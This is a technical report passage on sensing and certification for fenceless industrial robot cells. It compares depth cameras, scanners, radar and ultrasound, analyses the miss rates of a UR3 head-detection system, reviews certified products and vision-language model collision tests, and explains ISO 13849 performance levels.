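Sunlight also contains infrared, including the 850-nanometre wavelength that Veo Robotics lists for its sensors. This infrared adds noise and can mask a weak reflection. Sensors under a skylight may work well in the morning and lose readings at noon, so a builder should test the cell in the strongest sun it will get, with people in their darkest work clothes.

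### A single colour camera

An ordinary colour camera doesn't measure distance, so software has to infer it. One method assumes a body height and estimates distance from how tall the person appears in the image, so it places anyone shorter than that height too far away. If the software assumes a height of 1.75 m, it places a 1.60 m person standing 3 m away at 3.28 m. A person who bends down to half their height seems twice as far away.

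Another method finds where a person's feet touch the floor, but it fails when a table or crate hides them. Trained models can estimate depth from the whole picture, but their errors depend on how closely the cell resembles the training pictures, and the builder can't calculate the worst-case error from the lens and pixel size. A single colour camera is therefore a poor basis for a separation distance, though it may be good enough for an advisory warning.

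### Laser scanners, radar and ultrasound

Many factories use a flat laser scanner to detect people near a robot. A rotating mirror sends out laser pulses, and the scanner times their reflections, as DigiKey's *How to Select and Integrate Multi-Dimensional Safety Systems to Protect Workers* describes. The scanner covers a single horizontal slice, usually at leg height, so it detects the legs of someone walking up to the robot but not their outstretched arms or a person leaning in from outside the slice.

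The builder has to make up for this with distance. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation*, which predates the 2024 edition of ISO 13855, gives the allowance for reaching over the slice as

C = 1200 − 0.4H

in millimetres, where H is the scanner's height above the floor. At 300 mm, C is 1,080 mm. Added to the UR3's 800 mm, this makes 1,880 mm from the gripper, and everyone who walks through that space slows or stops the robot. A camera that reliably detected arms and hands could save much of this metre.

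Radar uses radio waves, so darkness and dust hardly affect it. It measures movement well and can pick up the slight motion of someone standing still. But it locates people less precisely from side to side than a camera does, so it needs a larger safety margin. Reflections from metal may also stop the robot when nobody is there.

Ultrasonic sensors time the echo of a sound too high to hear. According to Knut Sandven, head of the Norwegian sensor company Sonair, they are most useful where dust, glare, glass or poor lighting interferes with optical sensors. In *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified* (Wessling, 2026), he says that detection depends on an object's size and how well it reflects sound, so black jeans are no harder to detect than white ones. However, thick, soft clothing may absorb some of the sound, and a smooth surface at an angle can reflect it away.

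Sound is also slow, so an echo from 4 m away takes 23 ms to return, and a person walks 37 mm in that time. If the air warms by 10 °C and the sensor doesn't correct for it, its reading at 4 m is off by about 7 cm. Both effects are small enough to include in the separation distance. Compressed air, a common source of ultrasound in factories, could cause false stops.

False stops are hard to compare between products. The 2026 announcements of the systems described below promise more uptime or productivity, but none gives a false-stop rate.

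### Overhead or from the side

People rarely block each other from an overhead camera's view, and the camera's depth errors are mostly vertical. However, its view narrows towards the lens. If the UR3 camera's 4.2 m by 3.1 m field of view is measured on the floor, it covers only 2.1 m by 1.6 m at the height of a 1.7 m person's head. The neural network in that cell detects heads, so its usable coverage is the smaller area.

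With the base in the middle, a person's head would leave the picture 1,070 mm away along one axis and 790 mm away along the other. On the two nearer sides, a person could reach the 800 mm stop line with their head already out of view. The team recorded people beyond 1,550 mm, so probably either the base was off centre or the published area refers to a level above the floor. Moving the base off centre extends the view on one side but reduces it on the opposite side.

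The camera would have to hang at a height of 5.15 m to cover an area of 4.2 m by 3.1 m at head height. Each head would then take up fewer pixels, and a stereo camera's depth error would be almost four times as large. SafetyEYE had a similar limit. Industrie-Online gives its maximum view as about 72 square metres, but the system could detect arms only when mounted no higher than 4 m.

Someone who leans over the table may hide their own hands from an overhead camera, and the robot arm hides whatever is beneath it. A camera mounted to one side and angled down can see under the arm, but people, machines and the robot block more of its view. Part of its depth error is also horizontal, which directly affects the separation distance.

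Most cells need more than one camera. Modern Machine Shop describes a Veo system with four or more infrared cameras high above the robot, whose overlapping views are combined by software 30 times a second. Each Veo sensor also contained two imagers that observed the same scene, so the system could check every pixel. This check detects a faulty imager, but not a sleeve that is too dark for both imagers. A second camera on the other side of the cell may view the person from a better angle. Time-of-flight cameras with overlapping views can interfere with each other's readings, so they have to take turns or use different pulse rates.

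### Keeping the cameras aligned

Calibration gives the software each camera's position relative to the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019), an experiment with a KUKA arm and a depth camera, used a standard calibration tool. The team fixed the camera to a separate structure so that the robot's movements wouldn't shake it, and chose a position that minimized hidden areas.

A bracket can still slip, and a forklift or a cleaner can knock it. If the UR3's camera tilted by one degree, a point on the floor below it would appear to move by 60 mm. The error is larger for a colour camera that infers distance from a person's feet. If the camera is 3 m up and the person is 4 m away across the floor, a one-degree tilt shifts the calculated position by about 150 mm. The picture stays sharp and the detector keeps finding people, so staff may not notice the error.

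Builders can detect a camera that has been knocked out of position by putting fixed markers on the floor or the robot's base. The software checks that the markers appear where they should in the image and stops the robot if they don't. This check should run throughout the shift, because a check at start-up won't catch a camera that is knocked later. Slow drift below the alarm threshold still needs an allowance in Z_d.

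### Unseen space counts as occupied

According to Vu in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*, most software for infrared depth images sorts space into empty and occupied, so it can classify a dark trouser leg that returns no light as empty space. Veo's FreeMove system added an "unknown" state. It classified a space as empty only if a sensor could detect something behind it. If the sensors detected nothing in a space or behind it, FreeMove treated the space as occupied until it could establish otherwise.

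The rule also covers space hidden behind objects. Suppose a cabinet 2 m tall stands near an overhead camera 3.45 m up, with its far edge 1.5 m to the side of the camera. The camera can see the head of a 1.7 m person standing more than about 30 cm behind the cabinet, but a person crouching with their head at 1 m can be a metre behind it and remain hidden. A system that looks only for people would report the space as empty whenever the person is hidden. Under Veo's rule, the hidden area counts as a possible person, and the robot has to keep its distance from it.

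Some hidden areas move with the robot. When the arm swings a large panel across the cell, the space behind the panel becomes unknown, even if a camera saw it empty a moment earlier, because someone could have reached in since. Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute, combined tracking people with monitoring hidden space in *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring*.

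Taken literally, the rule would keep a robot from ever moving, because the robot's own body and every solid part hide some space. According to Modern Machine Shop, FreeMove looked for hidden volumes larger than about a loaf of bread. A hand fits into a smaller space, but the sensors would normally detect the arm. Veo also let users blank out large objects, such as workpieces, so that these objects didn't trigger a stop. The builder then has to make sure nobody can be inside or behind a blanked object.

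The UR3 cell doesn't follow the rule. Its software slows or stops the robot only for people it has detected and located, so it treats missing depth data as empty floor. Under the rule, it would have to treat the image borders, the space under the table and every patch without a reading as occupied. Parts of the 800 mm stop zone would probably be unknown most of the time, so the robot would hardly run until someone added cameras or blocked off those areas. The stoppages would be inconvenient, but they would show where the single camera can't protect anyone.

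### SafetyEYE and FreeMove

Pilz launched SafetyEYE in the 2000s with three greyscale cameras in one housing. According to Control Design's *Pilz Automation Safety's Camera-Based System*, entering a warning zone sounded an alarm and slowed the machine, and entering a detection zone stopped it. Pilz still had a web page for it, *SafetyEYE Safe camera system*, in April 2024, but the page describes safe camera systems in general terms, and it is unclear whether the company still sells SafetyEYE. Rockwell Automation withdrew a safety camera, the SC300, in September 2024, according to its *Guardmaster SC300 Safety Sensor*.

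Veo's FreeMove supported up to eight time-of-flight sensors and calculated a zone that moved with the robot. In 2021, Veo's founders announced that the German testing company TÜV Rheinland had certified the system to PL d, the second-highest grade of reliability for a safety function (Sobalvarro, Vu and Denenberg, in *Announcing Safety-Certified Veo FreeMove®*).

Despite the certificate, Veo sold substantially all of its assets to the warehouse-automation company Symbotic for $8.7 million in August 2024, as Crowe (2024) reports in *Symbotic acquires Veo Robotics for $8.7M*. Veo had raised $57 million. Symbotic (2024) said it would build FreeMove into its own warehouse system, and Veo's three founders joined Symbotic. Neither account explains the low price, so we can't conclude from it that the technology failed.

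### Systems on the market and what their certificates cover

| System | Sensors | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| SICK safeVisionary2 (2023) | 3D time-of-flight camera | PL c |
| Mantis MR-1 (2026) | Range sensors built into the robot | PL d |
| Sensory Robotics SR-1 (2026) | 3D time-of-flight sensors around an existing robot | PL d, Category 3 |
| Sonair ADAR One (2026) | 3D ultrasound | PL d, Category 2 |

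SICK sells safeVisionary2 as a component, so the builder still has to design the rest of the safety system. *3D time-of-flight sensor makes cobots safer* describes the sensor guarding the space at head height around a collaborative robot, so the robot has to stop only when a person's head enters that space. The sensor's grade is one below the others but matches the one that Amaya-Mejía and colleagues' risk assessment required for the UR3.

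The safeVisionary2's range needs checking because published figures differ. Cutting Tool Engineering's *SafeVisionary2* (2023) gave a safety range of 2 m in January, while Clayton Engineering's *Safety camera sensors safeVisionary2* (2023) gave a protective field of up to 4 m in June. The fully corrected stop distance for the UR3 was over 2.4 m from the base, so a camera mounted at the base could cover it only with the larger range.

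Sensory Robotics, a start-up in Cincinnati, announced the certification of SR-1 in June 2026. According to Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), the testing company UL certified it under UL 1740 and validated it to PL d, with a dangerous failure rate of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is about one dangerous failure in 660 years of continuous operation. The rate covers equipment faults but not the chance that a working sensor misses a dark sleeve.

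The company's other claims go further. Robotics and Automation News (2026) repeats that SR-1 makes heavy robots safe with "no restrictions on payload, reach, or speed". The sensors may impose no such limits, but the separation formula still limits the speed in a given space. University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics* (2026) tells manufacturers that they can safely remove the fence. The university supports the company and is helping it commercialise technology developed by the university's own inventors. None of the three accounts gives SR-1's range, its response time or the smallest object it can detect, all of which a buyer would need to calculate a separation distance.

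The MR-1 robot arm carries its sensors on board and, according to Hannover Messe's *Mantis Robotics Unveils MR-1* (2025), needs no external ones. This avoids the risk of someone knocking a wall-mounted camera out of alignment, but a large workpiece could still block the sensors' view. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) says that SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing company, issued the certificate. It covers ISO 10218-1, the part of the standard for the robot itself. The gripper, the workpiece and the layout of the cell still need their own assessment.

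That assessment matters because the arm can carry 5 kg at up to 10 m/s. At that speed the load alone has 250 joules of kinetic energy, so safety near people depends on the robot slowing down early enough. Mantis also overstated its record when it launched a two-armed successor in June 2026. The Robot Report's *Mantis Robotics launches dual-arm, fenceless robot* (2026) repeats the claim that the new model builds on years of certified operation without fences, but Mantis had announced the MR-1's certification only four months earlier.

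exida's public *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) for Sonair's ADAR One gives a dangerous failure rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and requires the sensor to detect people, body parts or hazardous objects above a certain size in a protective zone. The assessment included IEC 61496, the standard for sensors that protect people without touching them. The detection tests in that standard are designed for optical sensors, so Sonair used a newer standard, IEC 62998, to work out equivalent tests for a sensor that uses sound. The certificate also requires the builder to calculate the failure rate of the whole safety function, including the other components.

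Sonair calls ADAR One the first ultrasonic sensor to comply with the international standards. That broad claim is doubtful, because Pepperl+Fuchs also offers an ultrasonic safety system with PL d outputs. In Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation*, Sandven claims more narrowly that ADAR One is the first independently verified 3D sensor to use sound, which may well be true.

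### Detecting presence or recognising people

All of these products appear to use presence-based detection, which treats anything unexpected in the monitored space as a possible person. Sensory's publicity describes SR-1 as "continuously seeing people", but according to its press release, the robot stops for "someone or something". Sandven suggests that a certified sensor like his could help a humanoid robot tell people from objects, but the certified function covers both.

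Veo's FreeMove ruled out things that could not be human, without using machine learning. MIT Technology Review explains that machine-learning methods tend to be less predictable and harder to validate. Veo's founders said their method always defaulted to the safe conclusion when the data were ambiguous.

Presence-based detection causes more stops. *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation* notes as a drawback that SafetyEYE can't recognise people or make exceptions for expected objects, such as a trolley bringing parts. The UR3's neural network would ignore the trolley, because it reacts only to heads. But if it fails to recognise a head, the robot keeps moving, whereas a presence-based system would still stop for the unidentified object.

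## Detecting and locating people

Presence-based detection stops the robot for trolleys as well as people, while recognition-based detection may overlook a person.

### Stopping for anything, or only for people

Presence-based software usually starts from a recording of the empty cell. For each new depth image, it identifies which points belong to the robot, removes those and the recorded background, and treats any remaining object above a minimum size as a person. It doesn't rely on what people look like, so it works just as well when someone wears a helmet, crouches or carries a box in front of the chest, as long as the sensor gets a reading.

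Background subtraction is least reliable near the robot and the background objects it removes. If a worker rests a hand on the robot arm, the software may count the hand as part of the robot. This is more likely if the builder has widened the robot's outline so that loose cables don't cause stops. Anyone who stands still in the cell while the background is being recorded becomes part of it.

Recognition avoids needless stops and can locate a head or a hand, so the software can apply different limits to different parts of the body. A builder can safely combine recognition with presence-based detection by using recognition only to add precautions. Presence-based detection covers the stop zone, and farther out a neural network slows the robot for people but not for trolleys. If the network misses someone, the robot is still at full speed when they reach the stop zone, so the UR3's stop zone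 would need to extend at least 914 mm, the distance required at full speed, instead of 800 mm.

### Telling people from vehicles

Recognition can also remove caution, as in the 2021 proposal by Himmelsbach and colleagues to let delivery vehicles pass closer to the robot than people. They multiply the person's part of the separation formula by a factor T:

S = T·S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here S_h is the distance a person walks while the robot reacts and stops, and S_r and S_s are the distances the robot moves while reacting and braking. T is 1 for a person and 0 for a machine. At a robot speed of 2.5 m/s, setting T to 0 reduces the required separation distance from 3.5 m to 1.5 m. The team calculated this reduction but did not measure any resulting gain in the robot's output.

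The software sets T to 1 if the highest temperature in the image from a 32 by 32 pixel thermal sensor exceeds 24 °C. In a room at about 22 °C, the researchers took 100 readings of one person at each of eight distances, from 0.5 m to 4 m, and 100 of the empty room. With the narrow-angle version of the sensor, the measured temperature was more than 5 °C higher for the person than for the empty room at every distance.

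The dangerous error is missing a person because they appear cold to the infrared sensor. Clothing hides most of the body's heat, so the method depends largely on bare skin. At 0.5 m and 1 m, the sensor measured below the person's head, and the reading dropped because they wore long sleeves. The team suggests covering a vehicle's hot parts with glass, which blocks this kind of infrared, but a worker's visor might have the same effect. The tests involved only one person, so they can't show how often such misses would happen. The sensor updates only seven times a second, and a person walks 229 mm between readings.

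Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest that T could instead be the probability that the object is a person, but this would be unsafe. In their example, a probability of one half would reduce the allowance for walking from 2 m to 1 m, but a person would still walk the full 2 m.

Identifying the vehicle, for instance by a code on its side or a radio signal giving its position, would be safer because the robot would treat the vehicle as a person and stop if the identification failed. The team lists both options but chose temperature because small companies often have no such system and need something flexible.

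### From a picture to a distance

A recognition-based system has to use an image to calculate a distance before it can control the robot. In the UR3 cell, this takes five steps.

The neural network first draws a box around each head. If it misses one, the later steps have no input for that person unless the tracker is already following them.

The tracker, called SORT, estimates how each box is moving, predicts where it will be in the next frame, and matches its predictions to the new boxes. If a box is missing, SORT can use the prediction for a while. *Deep Learning for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, a companion paper by Duque Suárez, Amaya Mejía and colleagues on the same vision system, doesn't specify how long. The prediction assumes people keep moving as before. Suppose someone walking past the robot at 1.6 m/s turns towards it just as the network loses them. Half a second later, the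 tracker places them 0.8 m further along their old path, but they are 0.8 m closer to the robot.

A tracker can only follow people the network has already detected. It also has to drop a lost person's track eventually, and the system's designers must decide what happens then. If a track ends anywhere except at the edge of the picture, the person is still in the room, so the safe response is to stop the robot until the system finds them again or someone checks the cell.

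Tracking also takes time. On recorded video, SORT ran at 13 frames per second, whether it tracked one, two or three people. At that rate, each frame takes 77 ms, during which a person walks 123 mm. This report's earlier estimate of the UR3's response time assumed 30 frames per second. If the live system ran at 13, one frame of delay plus the measured stop with two people would take about 153 ms, longer than the 85.8 ms allowed in the worst case.

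The third step reads the depth Z at the centre of the box and calculates the person's position:

x = Z(u − c_x)/f_x, y = Z(v − c_y)/f_y, height = 3.45 m − Z

where u and v are the pixel coordinates of the box's centre, c_x and c_y those of the picture's centre, and f_x and f_y the focal lengths in pixels. Without a depth reading, the person has no position and the robot doesn't react to them. A wrong reading is easier to catch. If the software reads the floor beside the head, it puts the person too far out, but it also calculates a height of zero. It could use this as a check, provided that it stops the robot when the height is implausible. Discarding the detection would leave the person unprotected, and a low head may belong to someone who has fallen.

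Next, the software uses the calibration to convert the position from the camera's coordinates to the robot's. If the camera has moved since it was calibrated, every position will be wrong, and no later step can correct the error.

The last step finds the nearest person and sets the robot's speed based on the distance to them. If the system has missed that person, it uses the distance to the next nearest person. The UR3 software measures the distance to the robot's base, so it doesn't account for the arm's reach. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, David Bricher and Andreas Müller avoid this problem by calculating a box that encloses the whole arm in its current pose and measuring from the nearest point of the person's body to the box.

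At several of these steps, missing information causes the software to list fewer people, and the robot runs at full speed when the list is empty. A rule like Veo's, which treats unknown space as occupied, would slow or stop the robot instead.

### How often the UR3 system missed people

Amaya-Mejía and colleagues trained the detector on 21,222 images and report 92 percent accuracy on the test images. According to the companion paper, the images show people entering and leaving a bus station, filmed from above, and the detector found 92 percent of the heads in the test images. The figure therefore gives little indication of how well the detector works in the robot cell.

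Duque Suárez and colleagues also tested the detector in the laboratory, without the tracker. They filmed one person in nine videos of 200 frames each, with three levels of light and three kinds of head covering. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the person.

| Head | 43.5 lux | 320 lux | 613 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 14% | 26% | 33% |
| Partly covered with paper | 63% | 56% | 87% |
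| White helmet | 15% | 71% | 66% |

Over all nine videos, the detector missed the person in half of the frames. The paper puts this share at 46.1 percent for bare heads alone, but that seems to be an error, because its own counts add up to 24 percent. Surprisingly, more light made the results worse overall. Duque Suárez and colleagues attribute this to the training images, which often showed dim scenes and mostly bare heads. The helmet results matter most for factories, where many people wear helmets and the light is often at least 320 lux.

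The detector missed people even more often when several were in view. With one person present, it counted correctly in 87 percent of frames. With two people it found both in 23 percent, and with three it found all three in 8 percent. If each detection were independent of the others, the last two figures would mean that it found each person less than half the time.

The team added the tracker because of results like these. They then recorded a 900-frame video of people walking around the cell, labelled the heads by hand, and checked whether the system put each person in the right zone. Both papers report the same results for this test.

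| Distance from the base | Robot's response | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 800 mm | Stops | 97.9% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| 800 to 1,550 mm | Half speed | 91.9% | 99.4% | 81.9% |
| Over 1,550 mm | Full speed | 85.6% | 97.7% | 57.4% |

For the stop zone, precision is the share of the system's reports of a person in the zone that were correct, and recall is the share of people in the zone that the system reported. A false report stops the robot unnecessarily, but a missed person may be next to a moving arm, so recall is the measure of safety. Recall was 91.5 percent, which means the system missed about one case in twelve.

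Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system got right. The published percentages imply that about 234 of every 1,000 cases were in the stop zone. The system found 214 of these, missed 20 and gave about one false report. It also correctly placed the other 765 outside the zone, which brings its accuracy to 97.9 percent. A system that never reported anyone in the stop zone would still be about 77 percent accurate.

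In their conclusion, Amaya-Mejía and colleagues say it is feasible to remove the barriers around an industrial robot. They give the accuracy and precision for the stop zone there but omit the recall. Although the recall is in their table, anyone who reads only the conclusion will think the system misses far fewer people than it does. The companion paper describes the system as accurate 98 percent of the time inside the most critical zone, but the correct figure is 91.5 percent.

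The lowest detection rate, 57.4 percent in the outer zone, matters least because the robot runs at full speed there anyway. The 81.9 percent rate in the middle zone is more serious because the system missed a person in nearly one in five cases where the robot should have slowed down. The 800 mm stop distance is based on the robot having already slowed.

A detector normally gives each possible head a score and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more people but causes more false reports. The UR3 system had only about one false report in 200, and many more would be acceptable, so a lower threshold might well improve its recall. A lower threshold wouldn't help the system find people who have no depth reading, which the authors say is the likely reason for most misses in the outer zone.

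The results also don't show how long the misses lasted. Misses probably come in runs, because a helmet or a bent posture affects one frame after another. Three misses in a row are therefore probably more common than the 1 in 1,600 chance that an 8.5 percent miss rate would give if frames were independent. A builder needs to know the longest run, and 900 frames, or half a minute at 30 frames per second, are too few to find it.

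### Crouching, blocked views and unusual clothing

A person's head looks smaller from above when they crouch, appearing about 30 percent narrower to the UR3's camera if it drops from 1.7 m to 1 m above the floor. Someone bending forward may show the camera mostly their back. Bricher and Müller found that their body detector missed the person entirely in certain poses.

Their method also had trouble locating joints when something partly hid the body. This is common in shared work, because the robot arm, the table and the workpiece hide parts of the worker for much of a cycle. A person's arms are what reach towards the robot, but they were especially difficult to locate, whether the person stood or sat. Outstretched arms were hard to detect when someone sat far from the camera.

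Workers in semiconductor and pharmaceutical plants wear cleanroom suits, which distort the body's outline. BitCity (2026), an Italian technology site, reported in February that the electronics maker Omron had introduced a camera module trained to detect people in such suits, whether they stand, sit, crouch or lie down. Omron suggests pointing the camera straight up or down, or using two or more cameras at an angle. The article repeats Omron's claim of reliable detection but gives no detection rates, so a buyer would have to measure them.

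This retraining solves the problem for one type of clothing at a time. A detector that handles cleanroom suits may still miss a visitor in a rain cape, or someone wearing a pattern designed to fool it. Before relying on a detector, a builder should film people in the cell, in the clothes and postures the work involves, and count the misses separately for each condition, because an average would hide results like the 71 percent for a helmet.

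### Four ways to find a body

In a paper published in November 2025, Bricher and Müller compared four deep-learning methods in the same safety system. One draws a box around the body and another traces its outline. Pose estimation locates the joints, and body-part segmentation assigns each pixel to a part such as the head or an upper arm. All four used a depth camera to calculate distances.

The team measured the delay from when the robot controller switched on a light bulb in the camera's view to when the robot had slowed down. The delay is longest when the bulb lights up just after the camera has taken a picture, because the system must finish processing the old picture before it starts on the new one. To measure position errors, the team put markers on one person and compared the results with motion-capture measurements. Finally, a KUKA arm tightened three screws on an engine block while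 a worker did other jobs at the same block, ten times with each method.

| Method | Longest delay | Distance walked in that time | Largest position error | Average cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box around the body | 370 ms | 592 mm | 767 mm | 24.8 s |
| Outline of the body | 559 ms | 894 mm | 416 mm | 25.6 s |
| Joints | 305 ms | 488 mm | 206 mm | 22.8 s |
| Body parts | 812 ms | 1,299 mm | 151 mm | 22.8 s |

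The same job took 27.0 seconds with a laser scanner and 35.1 seconds with no sensor and a constant low speed. The best camera methods were about 15 percent faster than the scanner. The errors for the two whole-body methods are partly due to the test, because the nearest point of the body often had no marker.

The delays Bricher and Müller measured are much longer than the 28.3 ms that Amaya-Mejía and colleagues used for the UR3. Bricher and Müller timed everything from the event until the robot had slowed down, while the 28.3 ms left out part of the processing. Even with the fastest method, a person walks 488 mm during the delay, over three times the 137 mm between the UR3's stop line and its gripper at full reach.

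Locating joints or body parts could let a builder drop the allowance of about 850 mm for an outstretched arm, but only if the system finds arms reliably, and these methods had trouble doing so.

The robot's permitted speed also depends on which part of the body is nearest. Bricher and Müller measured contact forces and set limits of 50 mm/s for the head and 100 mm/s for hands and arms. If the software mistook a head for a hand, it would allow twice the speed and four times the kinetic energy. Bricher and Müller describe their system as a feasibility study, and the limitations they list include testing with only one person and one task. The study shows that locating body parts can save time, but the system would need far more testing before a builder could rely on it for safety.

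### A learned monitor on a production line

Presence-based detection can use a neural network too. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, describe a two-armed robot that soldered cables to electric motors in a Korean factory. It made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence, while workers came and went with parts. All of the authors work for Neuromeka, which built the system and owns the factory.

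A 3D laser scanner at the corner of the workstation measures the surroundings. The software divides the space into 5 cm cubes and marks those that the robot and its tools fill. Ten times a second, a neural network estimates which cubes contain something else, including cubes the scanner can't see. If more than 0.1 percent of the stop zone is occupied, the robot stops. If something is only in the outer zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table, the robot slows to 70 percent.

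With the 0.1 percent threshold, the system might miss small body parts. A stop zone of 2 m by 2 m by 1 m, for example, would contain 32,000 cubes, and the robot would stop only if more than 32 of them were occupied. A hand alone might fill fewer than that.

The team trained the network on simulated scenes in which moving boxes of random sizes stood in for people and other obstacles. A network trained only on these scenes reported obstacles in empty space, partly because the simulation left out cables and tubing. The team corrected this by taking half of the training examples from less than eight minutes of real recordings of the cell with nobody in it. This reduces false stops, but because all the real recordings showed an empty cell, the network may have become too likely to classify real data as empty. The system repeatedly slowed or stopped for workers during the production run, so the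 problem can't have been severe, but that doesn't establish how many people it missed.

To estimate the lost production, the team recorded 10 motors being made with workers present and replayed the data with different monitors. The team's own monitor added 9 percent to production time. A simpler monitor, which stopped the robot whenever the scanner registered anything within 0.2 m of the table, added 23 percent. The comparison favours the new system because the simpler one could only stop the robot, not slow it, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the neural network and how much from the option to slow down.

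Kim and colleagues also calculated the arms' kinetic energy if the robot hit someone in the outer zone. At 70 percent speed, the faster arm has 0.295 joules, less than the 0.49 joules they allow for a hand but more than the 0.11 joules for a face. They consider contact with the face unlikely because the robot works below head height. Energy rises with the square of speed, so at full speed the arm has about 0.60 joules. If the monitor missed a hand and the robot didn't slow down, the impact could exceed the hand limit. Kim and colleagues call the monitor a research prototype and say certification would need more rigorous validation.

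### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures, so a builder could in principle ask it whether the robot is about to hit someone. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, tested this with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6. Their benchmark, TouchSafeBench, uses simulated homes in which a mobile robot moves around a person. Each question shows three moments from a scene. In one task, the model decides whether the robot is safe, touching an object or touching a person. In the other, it decides which kind of collision, if any, is about to happen. Each task has 450 clips, divided equally among the three answers.

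The answers are scored with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the three possible answers and averages the results. Random guessing would score about 33 percent. The best model scored 56.2 percent on current collisions and 51.2 percent on future ones. A human expert who labelled a sample of the same clips, with access to all the camera views, scored 74.1 and 75.3 percent.

Macro-F1 combines misses with false alarms, so recall is again useful as a separate measure. On average, the models recognised 39 percent of the clips in which the robot was touching a person and 57 percent of those in which it was about to. They also gave many false alarms. With all camera views, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 74 percent of the clips in which the robot came close to a person but didn't touch anything, compared with 22 percent for the expert. Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google trained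 for robotics, gave fewer false alarms but had no better overall score.

Adding depth images didn't consistently help. The models received depth as a picture, without the measurements that would relate it to the robot's body. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a mobile robot among people, with 50 clips for each task. It classified scenes as safe or near-collisions with 52 percent accuracy, which is about chance. Its distance estimates correlated only weakly with the measured distances (0.24).

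These scores don't apply directly to a factory arm under a fixed overhead camera, and newer models may do better. But GPT-5.5 estimated distances poorly on the real recordings, and speed and separation monitoring depends on distance. A depth camera measures distance directly. Wang and colleagues suggest leaving the geometry to a separate system and using the language model to explain and check that system's results.

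## Testing and certifying the system

The UR3's vision system failed to detect people in the stop zone in 8.5 percent of cases. The reliability required of the safeguard determines whether a builder can accept such a figure. ISO 13849, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades reliability in Performance Levels (PL) from a (lowest) to e (highest).

### Choosing a Performance Level

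To choose a level, the builder imagines the robot without the safeguard and judges how badly it could injure someone, how often people come within its reach, and whether they could get out of the way. An injury is slight if it normally heals, like a bruise, and severe if it is permanent or fatal. As a rule, exposure is frequent if someone enters more than once every 15 minutes. The chance of avoiding harm depends mostly on how suddenly the danger arises and whether the person has room to step back.

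| Injury | Exposure | Level if people can avoid harm | Level if they scarcely can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent | b | c |
| Severe | Rare | c | d |
| Severe | Frequent | d | e |

Amaya-Mejía and colleagues arrived at PL c for the UR3 and give PL d as the requirement for standard industrial robots. They reason that a collaborative arm poses less risk but that people are near it more often. With frequent exposure, the table gives PL c only if one assumes that injuries are slight and that people can scarcely avoid them.

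The grade therefore holds only if the injuries are slight. That is a reasonable assumption for a bump from an empty gripper. If the arm carries a screwdriver or a sheet of metal at eye level, the injury could be permanent, and the table gives a grade of d or e. Anyone who copies the cell for another job has to repeat the assessment.

### What PL c and PL d require

Each level sets a limit on PFH, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it leaves people unprotected, as when a camera keeps sending an old picture. A power supply failure that stops the robot doesn't count. PL c requires a PFH below three in a million, and PL d below one in a million. A system running around the clock at the PL c limit would fail dangerously once in 38 years on average, and one at the PL d limit once in 114 years.

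The limit applies to the whole chain from camera to brake, so the builder adds up the PFH of the camera, the computer, the connection to the robot and the robot's own stop function. Certified sensors come with a PFH value, but consumer cameras and ordinary computers don't. Sonair's ADAR One, for example, has a PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 15 percent of the PL d limit.

Good components alone can't reach PL d. A single computer that fails dangerously once in ten years of operation has a rate of 11 dangerous failures per million hours, which is only enough for PL a. In most designs, ISO 13849 allows a builder to claim at most 100 years between dangerous failures for one channel, meaning one path from sensor to stop. Even 100 years is 1.14 failures per million hours, just over the PL d limit. A PL d system therefore has to detect its own faults or have a second channel that still works when the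 first one fails.

A common form of self-diagnosis is a watchdog, a separate circuit that receives a signal from the computer at fixed intervals and stops the robot if the signal doesn't come. If such tests catch 90 percent of the dangerous failures in the ten-year computer, about 1.1 undetected dangerous failures per million hours remain, not counting faults in the test equipment.

With redundancy, two computers each monitor the cell, and either can stop the robot. They will rarely break down at the same time by chance, but a power surge or a bug in shared software could disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If each computer fails once every ten years on average, and 2 percent of one computer's failures also disable the other, common causes alone contribute 0.23 failures per million hours, nearly a quarter of the PL d allowance.

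ISO 13849 sorts these designs into categories:

- Category B is a single channel of ordinary components. It can reach PL b at most.
- Category 1 is a single channel of well-tried components and can reach PL c. Microprocessors don't count as well tried, so a computer running a neural network can't use this route.
- Category 2 adds regular self-tests.
- In Category 3, no single fault may disable the protection.
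- Category 4 also has to withstand a build-up of undetected faults.

A vision system needs Category 2 or higher to reach PL c. It usually needs Category 3 to reach PL d, though Category 2 can be enough with thorough tests and long-lived components.

The UR3 cell probably falls short of PL c, the level its designers chose. One Kinect and one detection program send ordinary ROS messages to the robot controller, and Amaya-Mejía and colleagues report no PFH, second channel or self-test. This design resembles Category B, which can reach PL b at most. The team proposes the vision system as a way "to achieve the required PLc level", but none of their experiments tests what happens when a part fails. If the computer froze while the robot was moving at full speed, the robot might continue at that speed.

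Such gaps are normal in a laboratory prototype, but not in a system that replaces a fence.

### Broken parts and overlooked people

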